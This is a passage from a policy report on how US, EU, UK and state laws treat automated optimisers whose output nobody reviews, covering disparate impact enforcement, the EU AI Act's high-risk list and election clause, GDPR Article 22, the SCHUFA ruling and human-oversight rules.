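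- **Employment.** A letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott cites a September 2025 news report that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact complaints. The agency also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*.

The EEOC's current chair, Andrea Lucas, says federal laws against employment discrimination "remain firmly in place", according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). She was talking about harassment guidance, but her statement accurately describes the statutes. A president can't repeal an act of Congress, and Congress reaffirmed disparate impact in employment in 1991. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that disparate impact also applies to housing, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* points out.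 It remains unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's narrowing of disparate impact in credit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

Private claimants can still sue in employment and housing, but they lose help with detecting discrimination. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, and a worker whose complaint it closes loses that help. In July 2026 the agency also voted to propose ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, argues that discrimination becomes easier to deny without such figures. The reports wouldn't reveal how software assigns shifts, but they can help an investigator decide where to look. The EEOC's capacity is small in any case. Littler (2026)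 counts about 97 substantive lawsuits nationwide in the year to September, across all types of employment discrimination.

Supporters of existing law can fairly respond that a government unwilling to enforce discrimination law might not enforce a rule on human review either. The order also has no effect in the EU, where discrimination law also covers unintended disadvantage. But the response doesn't defend the American position that Chopra and colleagues stated in 2023, which relied on agencies using their powers vigorously. Burrows herself now calls the law on disparate impact "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI.

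### What this position predicts

If existing law is enough, authorities and private claimants should be finding and winning cases about feeds, prices, ads and assignments without any rule about human review, even when the company can prove that nobody saw the output. In the US, states and private claimants should keep bringing such cases while the federal agencies hold back. The litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software and the settlement over Meta's housing ads may be early examples.

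One way to test whether existing law is enough is to take harmful patterns that researchers or journalists uncovered independently and count how many led to a remedy. This is a better test than counting successful cases, because a harm that nobody detects never becomes a case. If most of the patterns led to no remedy, or if courts accepted that the harm was real but dismissed the claims for lack of intent or agreement, that would be strong evidence that existing law is not enough.

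## How the EU AI Act treats output that people are not exposed to

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the claim that oversight rules miss backend optimisers, because one of its clauses, on elections, explicitly depends on whether people are exposed to a system's output. The rest of the Act mostly does not depend on exposure, and it can cover software whose output nobody reads.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition doesn't mention anyone reading those outputs. A routing plan changes a physical environment when a sorting machine carries it out, and a relevance score changes a virtual one when it reorders a feed.

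The word "infers" excludes some optimisers from the Act's definition of an AI system. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some systems that only speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. The Act therefore covers a parcel firm's routing software if it learns from past deliveries, but may not cover a rival's decades-old routing algorithm at all.

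### Where the main duties begin

Few duties follow from the definition alone. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas of life. Most backend optimisers could qualify only through Annex III.

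The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). The provider must also write technical documentation that includes "what the system is designed to optimise for", which may be the most useful thing an inspector could learn about an optimiser.

Annex III already covers several kinds of optimiser.

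| What the software does | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Dispatches ambulances, police or fire engines | Yes |
| Assigns pupils to schools | Yes |
| Places targeted job advertisements | Yes |
| Allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits | Yes |
| Sets premiums for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Sets prices in an ordinary shop | No |
| Ranks posts in a general social media feed | No |
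| Plans parcel routes | No |

None of the "yes" entries requires anyone to see the output. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A company can't take a dispatch system off the list by adding or removing a reviewer.

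The first premise of the argument in section 2 is that oversight rules apply only once somebody reads an output, faces a decision or can step in. That premise is therefore wrong about most of Annex III. Shop prices, feeds and parcel routes fall outside the rules simply because lawmakers didn't list them. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only under conditions set out in the Act.

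The entry on infrastructure covers only safety components in road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that software has no safety function if it serves only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines on infrastructure in much the same way. Software that prevents a dangerous overload on a power grid would presumably be high-risk, while software that only makes the grid cheaper to run would not.

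Even a listed system can avoid high-risk status. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four exceptions, for software that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects departures from past decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
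- prepares material for a later assessment

Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

Optimisers will seldom qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. According to the draft guidelines, scoring or ranking the data for a decision is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour.

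### The election clause

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes a system if "natural persons are not directly exposed" to its output, and gives the example of tools that organise, optimise or structure campaigns administratively or logistically. (A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.) No other entry in Annex III contains an exclusion of this kind.

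The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no entry on elections. The European Parliament added one in June 2023, and it already included the exclusion. Parliament also voted to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, which would have covered the feeds of Facebook and X. In the final negotiations, Parliament and the member states kept the election entry and dropped the one on platforms.

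The European Commission's *Recital 62* page says the election entry is meant to address "undue external interference with the right to vote" and to prevent harm to democracy and the rule of law. Harm to democracy is a societal harm in Smuha's sense. The recital then repeats the exclusion almost word for word without explaining why it should depend on exposure.

Under the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, point 8(b) has two conditions. The provider must intend the system to influence an election or people's votes, and people must be directly exposed to its output. Influencing turnout counts as well as influencing the choice of candidate, so software intended to keep a rival's supporters at home would meet the first condition.

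| System | Intended to influence votes? | Are voters exposed? | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| Software that targets political ads | Yes | Yes, to the ads | High-risk |
| General feed that includes political posts | No | Yes | Not high-risk |
| Software that schedules rallies and manages volunteers | Indirectly at most | No | Not high-risk |
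| Software that picks which voters to visit | Yes, if it aims to win votes | No | Not mentioned |

Feeds fail the first condition even though the European Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions in practice. Point 8(b) depends on a system's intended use, not its actual results. A chatbot intended to win votes is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, while a feed that moves thousands of votes by accident is not. This is a serious limitation in a law about optimisers, because the problem is often their side effects, as with the ragebait on X.

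In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, a campaign group, welcomes the draft as clearer and broader than it had expected. But it wants the Commission to state separately that a recommender system is in scope if someone has specifically tuned it to promote or suppress election content. The draft mentions "specialised recommender systems" only as part of ad targeting.

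The exposure requirement also produces an odd result for electoral maps. The draft counts redrawing constituency boundaries as influencing an election's outcome. If a governing party used an optimiser to find the boundaries that would win it the most seats, the software would easily meet the first condition. But its output is a map that goes to officials, and voters see only a ballot paper with different candidates. Unless the Commission interprets "directly exposed" broadly, the optimiser would not be high-risk, even though it might affect the result in more seats than any chatbot.

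### A chatbot and a list of doors

Suppose a party buys two AI systems for a close mayoral election. The first is a chatbot on the party's website that debates housing policy with visitors and tries to win them over. The second is a scheduler that decides which doors volunteers knock on and sends the addresses to their phones without anyone at headquarters reading the list first.

The chatbot is plainly high-risk, since the Commission's draft gives almost the same example. The scheduler needs a closer look. For each resident it estimates how much a visit would add to the party's lead:

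expected gain = (chance of supporting the party − chance of supporting its rival) × increase in the chance of voting

| Resident | Supports the party | Supports the rival | Increase in chance of voting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10% | 1 point | 0.008 votes |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 5 points | 0.020 votes |
| Carl | 30% | 70% | 5 points | −0.020 votes |

Ben gets the first visit. Anna is a more reliable supporter, but she will almost certainly vote anyway. Carl gets no visit, because reminding him to vote would probably help the rival. None of them sees a score, and Carl never learns that the software excluded him.

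This scheduler is intended to affect turnout, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who counts as exposed. The exclusion makes more sense if only voters count, and they see only the volunteer, so the scheduler is probably outside the high-risk list. Point 8(b) refers to natural persons in general, which could include the volunteer who reads Ben's address on a phone. But campaign staff read the output of practically every logistics tool, so if they counted, the exclusion would cover almost nothing.

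The draft guidelines don't settle the matter, because their closest examples support different answers. They exclude software that manages volunteers or selects topics for a campaign to focus on, but they include software that optimises the delivery of political ads. The ad software does much the same job as the scheduler, since both use data about people to choose who receives a message that somebody else wrote. The main difference is that the ad software shows people the message directly, whereas the scheduler relies on a volunteer to deliver it at the door. But the volunteer has no say in which doors the software picks, so using a volunteer doesn't provide a check on that choice.

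The Act's strict rule on profiling doesn't apply to the scheduler either. Under that rule, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The scheduler profiles every resident in the city, but the exclusion takes it off the list. The exclusion also removes the lighter duties to document and register that come with the Article 6 exceptions, so the public might have no record that the software exists.

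The party could lose this advantage by connecting the two systems. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so that companies can't escape the rules by splitting up a product. If the scheduler passed Ben's details to the chatbot, which then sent him messages about housing, the two would probably count as one high-risk system. It is less clear how the rules would apply if the software gave the volunteer a personalised script to read aloud.

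The European Commission also excludes software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver, because it says the software isn't intended to influence the election. That reasoning is hard to accept, since parties write slogans to win votes. A better reason would be that someone at the party reads each slogan before the public does, but that wouldn't justify excluding software that lists doors for canvassers to visit when nobody checks the list.

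### How much canvassing moves votes

Whether this matters depends partly on whether a visit changes what people do. In a classic 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned non-partisan reminders to vote among about 30,000 registered voters. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000) reports that face-to-face visits raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached.

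*Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, 2019) pooled the available experiments and found a substantially smaller effect than in the United States. Two new Danish experiments found no effect. The European estimate is still quite uncertain because there have been far fewer trials.

Changing someone's choice of candidate seems harder than getting them to vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 American field experiments, including nine of their own, and estimated an average persuasive effect of zero. One of the rare exceptions occurred when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. This suggests that choosing which voters to contact can matter even when contact has no effect on average.

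A French experiment found the opposite pattern. Vincent Pons worked with François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, whose volunteers knocked on about five million doors, and randomised the visits by precinct so that he could use official vote counts. In *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), he reports that the visits didn't affect turnout but won Hollande enough votes to account for about a quarter of his winning margin in the second round.

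These studies measured the effect of visits, not of the software that chose the doors, so any estimate of a scheduler's value depends on assumptions. If volunteers in the mayoral race speak to 5,000 people, and each conversation raises the chance of voting by 4 percentage points, 200 more people vote. If the volunteers choose doors at random in an evenly divided city, about 100 of those voters support each side and the lead doesn't change. If the scheduler finds doors where 90% of people support the party, the party gains 180 votes and its rival gains 20, so the party's lead grows by 160. If each conversation has an effect of only 1 point, which may be more realistic in Europe, the lead grows by 40.

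In this example, the whole gain comes from choosing which doors to knock on, and it is modest. It could decide a close council or mayoral race but would not change the result of a comfortable national victory. A human organiser with a map and a list of past supporters could also achieve much of it, so the software itself would add even less.

Campaigns can also change who votes without changing who wins. *Increasing Inequality* (Enos, Fowler and Vavreck, 2014) reanalysed earlier turnout experiments and found that contact usually mobilised likely voters more than people who seldom voted, which widened the turnout gap between them. A scheduler designed to maximise response would tend to send volunteers back to the people who respond, and the residents it neglected would have no reason to complain because they never expected a visit.

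### The case for the exclusion

There are good reasons to exempt campaign logistics tools from the high-risk rules. Without the exclusion, the maker of a tool for scheduling volunteers might have to meet the same duties as the maker of a credit-scoring system, and small parties would be least able to afford the higher price. Supervision also carries a political risk, because authorities can demand documents about high-risk systems, and a governing party might abuse that power to study its opponents' strategy. The European Commission stresses that trying to influence political opinions is a legitimate part of an election.

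Canvassing is also fairly open. Ben knows which party the volunteer represents, and he can argue or shut the door. A chatbot can hold thousands of private conversations at once and adjust its arguments to each person.

These reasons are much stronger for excluding rotas and rally schedules than for excluding the selection of voters. Carl never has a conversation at the door, so the openness of such conversations doesn't help him. The text excludes every election system whose output people are not directly exposed to, since it mentions logistics only as an example, after "such as".

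EPD proposes a narrower test, under which software that analyses voters would be in scope if its output "feeds directly into voter-facing influence activities", such as the targeting of ads. The rota would remain out of scope, but the list of doors would probably be covered. The Commission would have to interpret "directly" strictly, because nearly everything a campaign does eventually reaches voters.

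EPD would still exclude software that maintains lists of eligible voters because the software has an administrative purpose, although EPD accepts that errors in the lists could affect participation. But a system that wrongly removed 500 people from the register could prevent more votes than the scheduler gained, so intended purpose is a poor guide to the size of an effect here too.

### Other rules that might apply

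Three other sets of EU rules could apply to the party's software even if it isn't high-risk.

The first is Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency duties. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. The chatbot's provider would have to ensure that users know it is a machine. The scheduler doesn't talk to voters or make content for them, so Article 50 imposes no duties in its case.

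Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be the system's objective. This is broader than the 2021 wording that Smuha criticised, because it mentions groups and covers more kinds of harm. A chatbot that invented a criminal record for the rival candidate might break this rule. A scheduler doesn't deceive anyone by sending an honest volunteer to Ben's door or by skipping Carl.

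Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, comes closest to filling the gap. It has applied in full since October 2025 and requires political ads to carry a label identifying the sponsor. For online ads, it also restricts how advertisers target people and how platforms optimise delivery. Anyone using personal data for either purpose must have collected it from the person concerned, with explicit consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity.

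These restrictions regulate the choice of who receives a message, which is what the scheduler does, but they apply only to online advertising. A party would need Ben's consent to use his data to show him an online ad, but the targeting rules don't apply if it sends a volunteer to his house instead. Data protection law still limits how the party can use information about residents' political views, though it doesn't require anyone to examine the overall pattern of visits. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with the Regulation, which may make door lists more attractive to campaigns.

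The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk are the main source of duties for feeds. The 2026 amendments make that law's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems that are part of the largest platforms.

### When the duties start

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and the 2026 amendments delayed the ones that matter most for output that people are not exposed to. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

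| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on harmful manipulation and most other prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, as the law firm Cobalt points out in its note on the amendments |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark synthetic content, for generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

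France is due to elect a president in April 2027. A persuasive chatbot in that campaign would face the rules on transparency, manipulation and political ads, but the high-risk duties would not yet apply. The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by February 2026 but had only a draft by May. In September, EPD expected the final version by the end of the year.

The European Parliament and Council also exempted systems that are on the market before December 2027 from the high-risk duties, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could launch its chatbot in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years by leaving the design alone. It may be difficult to say when an optimiser's design has changed significantly, because many small adjustments, like X's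 to its ranking weights, can add up to a very different ranking.

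## Rules that apply only when a machine decides about a person

The AI Act's main duties do not apply until December 2027, but the EU has restricted automated decisions since May 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

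Companies may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result. Human review therefore comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even if nobody sees the system's output, unlike the AI Act's clause on elections. It applies more readily to an optimiser that nobody supervises than to one with a careful reviewer. Most backend optimisers still fall outside it, chiefly because their effect on any one person is too small or because they aren't deciding about a person at all.

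### How a ranking, a price or a route falls outside

Article 22 applies only to decisions, but the GDPR doesn't define the word. A social network could argue that its software only puts posts in order and that users decide what to read, much as Yeung distinguishes guiding a decision from making one. This argument is weaker when the order determines the outcome, as when software ranks a job applicant 400th out of 500 and the employer interviews only the top 20.

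Article 22 also requires the decision to be solely automated. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators finalised in 2018, human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the "authority and competence to change the decision". Because an officer considers each suggested refugee placement, that software is probably outside Article 22. Nobody reviews a parcel plan that goes straight to a sorting machine, so the plan meets this requirement. Adding a competent reviewer can therefore take a system outside Article 22, but it doesn't affect whether the system is on the AI Act's high-risk list.

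These rules do not cover a market-wide price because they apply only to decisions about a particular individual. When the shop in the earlier example charges everyone £11, it sets a price for the product without deciding anything about any shopper. Personalised pricing does involve decisions about individuals, because it means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Under the regulators' guidelines, such a decision could be significant, for example if the price is so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product or service.

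Article 22 covers only decisions with a large enough effect on a person, and this condition excludes more optimisers than any other part of the article. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under the guidelines, most targeted advertising has too minor an effect to qualify, but there are exceptions, such as repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. The order of posts in a feed, or a parcel arriving at six instead of noon, will rarely affect someone enough to qualify.

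A ranking system can make a significant decision about the person who wrote a post without making one about anyone who reads it. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X after its software had quietly restricted the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić used for his work.

Small effects on different people can't be added together to bring a decision under Article 22. The pricing software in the earlier example took £31.2 million in total, but no shopper lost more than £15.60. Article 22 also has no equivalent of the 80% rule in American employment law, which compares results between groups.

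The rules are less clear when small effects fall repeatedly on the same person. If an app pays a driver 40p less per trip than it would have paid using different data, a driver who makes 20 trips a day, 250 days a year, loses £2,000 a year. A court might call the effect trivial if it looked at each fare separately, but almost certainly would not if it looked at the pay system as a whole.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the broader approach in April 2023, when it held that Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares, because these automated decisions significantly affected the drivers. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22 of the GDPR. Ride-hailing is probably the clearest case of a backend optimiser covered by that article, because the software makes decisions about identifiable people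 that determine what they earn.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many optimisers produce a score that another system acts on, so the supplier of the score can say that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made this argument in a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice (C-634/21).

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had worked out the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

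The court disagreed in December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a poor score.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain the score to the applicant but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA could explain the score but wouldn't have to. Any two companies could create the same gap if one ran an optimiser and the other acted on its output.

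The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A regulator therefore doesn't need to wait for a complaint. This partly answers Smuha's worry about people who don't know that software has harmed them, although the regulator still has to discover the harm.

The SCHUFA reasoning should also apply when one machine passes a score to another. Suppose a fraud-detection company scores customers from 0 to 100, and a bank's software automatically closes any account that scores above 80. In one respect, the reasoning fits this case better than one involving a loan officer, because the officer might sometimes disregard a score and the software never does. The bank's system draws on the score as strongly as possible, so under the ruling the fraud-detection company would have made a decision. The effect on the customer, who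 loses a bank account, is plainly significant.

If an online shop's software used the same score to cancel an order for a £20 kettle, it would rely on the score just as heavily, but the effect would probably be too small for the rule to apply. Similarly, the program that orders posts in a feed relies completely on their relevance scores, but it doesn't significantly affect the reader. SCHUFA weakens the defence that another system made the decision, but the effect on an individual must still be serious.

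The ruling may be unnecessary when one company runs both systems, because that company is responsible for the whole chain and a court can treat the final result as the decision.

The court gave no percentage, so how much reliance is enough is also uncertain. If a lender refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, it draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 600, it is much less clear whether it does. Scores that feed into a larger calculation are even harder to judge. In the earlier ad auction, the college won because its estimated chance of a response was higher, but the shoe shop would have won by bidding more than £3, so the result depended on both the estimates and the bids. A supplier might avoid the ruling by persuading its customers to combine its score with several others.

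### What the person can find out

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Although the monthly payment was small, being unable to get an ordinary phone contract can matter much more than €10.

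The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

In such an explanation, the company might tell a driver that it offered £6.80 for a trip because the driver had accepted 80% of recent requests, and that it would have offered £7.20 at 90%. The driver could then check the figure, dispute it or accept more requests. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it would have to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

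The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for Article 22 decisions, so readers of a feed and customers waiting for a parcel have no clear right to it. They can still ask a company what personal data it holds about them, but the answer may not show how the software used that data.

Even a perfect explanation of one result may fail to show an effect that appears only across many results. A delivery firm could truthfully tell every household in a district that the van came to its street last because that order made the round three minutes shorter. None of them would learn from this that the software had put their district last all year.

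### The unfinished reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the one that amended the AI Act. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

One change is to the structure of Article 22, which would state that a company may fully automate a significant decision only in the three permitted situations, and would drop the person's "right not to be subject to" such a decision. Logically, a ban with three exceptions forbids the same decisions as a permission limited to those three situations. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference would matter if courts took the new wording as a reason to read the exceptions more generously.

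The other change, which has a more direct effect, concerns when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Regulators read that word strictly and expect companies to use a less intrusive method if one would work. A small lender with 30 applications a day could probably have staff decide them, so it would struggle to show that full automation was necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer count against the lender.

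Member states negotiate their position on such proposals in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the first compromise had dropped the weakening of Article 22. But the change returned in a different form in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May. This draft restored the "right not to be subject" wording but still allowed a company to automate a decision that a human could take. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

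Germany and Poland then led a group of countries that blocked the whole compromise at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Ambassadors considered a new version on 7 October but did not adopt it, and they agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

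The published accounts of the October position focus on other subjects. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* discusses personal data, AI training, cookies and cybersecurity without mentioning Article 22. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what member states were considering, but it doesn't establish what they finally agreed.

None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and members have already tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in November that simplification does not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

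The outcome will make little difference to most backend optimisers. The Commission's wording and the May draft both change when a company may automate a significant decision, but they barely change the definition of such a decision, so a feed or a route that falls outside Article 22 today would still fall outside it.

The Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data could matter more. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. An advertising firm that knows someone only as user 48213 might then have no GDPR duties towards that person, even if it used the data to choose every ad they saw. White reports that the Council has kept the existing definition, although Rijo describes the Council's version as relative to who holds the data, with new rules on data with names removed.

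Under the May draft, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would also publish a single EU list of the kinds of data processing that require an impact assessment. The duty to carry out an assessment depends on a high risk to people's rights, whether or not there is a solely automated decision. The Board could, in principle, list large-scale ranking or work allocation, and companies would then have to assess the risks before anyone could point to a decision about themselves.

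### How much human involvement is enough

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies there have generally been free to automate significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could change the scope of the rules without a new Act.

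California's privacy agency instead lists the subjects that its rules on automated decision-making technology cover. The rules apply to decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and often let people opt out. An earlier draft also covered behavioural advertising and software that substantially helped a person to decide. The agency removed both after businesses objected, and the final rules expressly exclude advertising.

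The rules are unusually precise about the human reviewer, who must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have "the authority to make or change the decision". A manager who approves whatever the software suggests doesn't meet this standard.

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law takes effect in January 2027. The 2024 Act would have applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The new law applies when software "materially influences" such a decision. Both standards can cover software even when a person makes the final decision.

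All four laws would probably cover the decisions of a clerk who accepts every loan recommendation from software without opening the file. They differ in how they treat the decisions of a clerk who reads each file, understands how the software works and overturns one recommendation in ten.

| Law | Words that set the threshold | Does the careful clerk take the software out of scope? |
|---|---|---|
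| EU, GDPR Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Usually, but SCHUFA may still catch the company that supplies the score |
| UK, 2025 Act | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Yes |
| California, 2025 rules | a decision "without human involvement" | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 law | "materially influence" | No, if the software still affects the result |

Colorado's approach removes the incentive to add a reviewer just to avoid the law. It also covers more software that helps people without controlling them, which adds to the burden on harmless tools. But neither approach does much to regulate the backend optimisers at the centre of this debate. These systems have no reviewer to begin with, so the rules on how much a reviewer must be involved are rarely why they escape regulation.

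### Five systems compared

The table below applies these laws to five systems as they typically work. It combines the EU and the UK because their rules apply under nearly the same conditions, although the SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts. "Arguable" means the answer depends on the facts or on a point that courts have not settled.

Small changes to a system can change whether these laws apply. The rent software here recommends a price for a vacant flat, whoever applies. If it used a sitting tenant's data to set the renewal rent, the tenant would have an arguable case under all of these laws. The parcel row concerns the household waiting for a delivery. The driver is better protected than the household, because California's rules also list the allocation of work to employees, and the EU's Platform Work Directive separately covers people who work through apps.

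| System | EU and UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, for a reader | **Not covered.** The order of posts rarely has a significant effect on one reader. | **Not covered.** Feeds are not on the list of subjects. | **Not covered.** Feeds are outside the listed fields. |
| Rent recommendation | **Not covered.** The software prices the flat, not the tenant. | **Not covered.** The price doesn't grant or deny a home to a particular person. | **Not covered.** Every applicant faces the same rent. |
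| Ad delivery | **Arguable.** Most ads are too minor, but targeting people in debt with loan ads might not be. | **Not covered.** The rules exclude advertising. | **Not covered.** Showing someone a job ad doesn't decide whether they get the job. |
| Driver pay | **Covered.** The software sets an individual's income without a reviewer, as in the Uber case. | **Covered.** The list includes contractors' pay for each assignment. | **Arguable.** The law covers employment, but many drivers are contractors. |
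| Parcel routing, for a household | **Not covered.** A later delivery is rarely significant. | **Not covered.** Deliveries are not on the list of subjects. | **Not covered.** Deliveries are outside the listed fields. |

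## What a human reviewer can and cannot see

Supporters of a third position accept that human review often fails but blame the way organisations set it up. They think a reviewer with enough time, information and authority can keep an automated system in check, so the law should require good review instead of giving up on it. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses three reasons for involving a person. A person may catch errors and biases that a machine would repeat. Courts can hold a person liable, but not a machine. And a person can take account of circumstances, like a teacher who learns that a pupil is falling behind because he is caring for his siblings.

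This kind of empathy matters less for a feed or a parcel plan, because nobody explains their circumstances to the reviewer. The main reasons to review backend optimisers are to catch errors and to have somebody to hold responsible.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output when they think it is wrong. *Article 14 human oversight* adds that they must be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

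These are powers to step in, and Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to use them before an output takes effect. An ambulance dispatch system could comply while sending out every crew automatically, as long as a supervisor could monitor it and intervene. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is an exception. The rule quoted by the Council of Europe says nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

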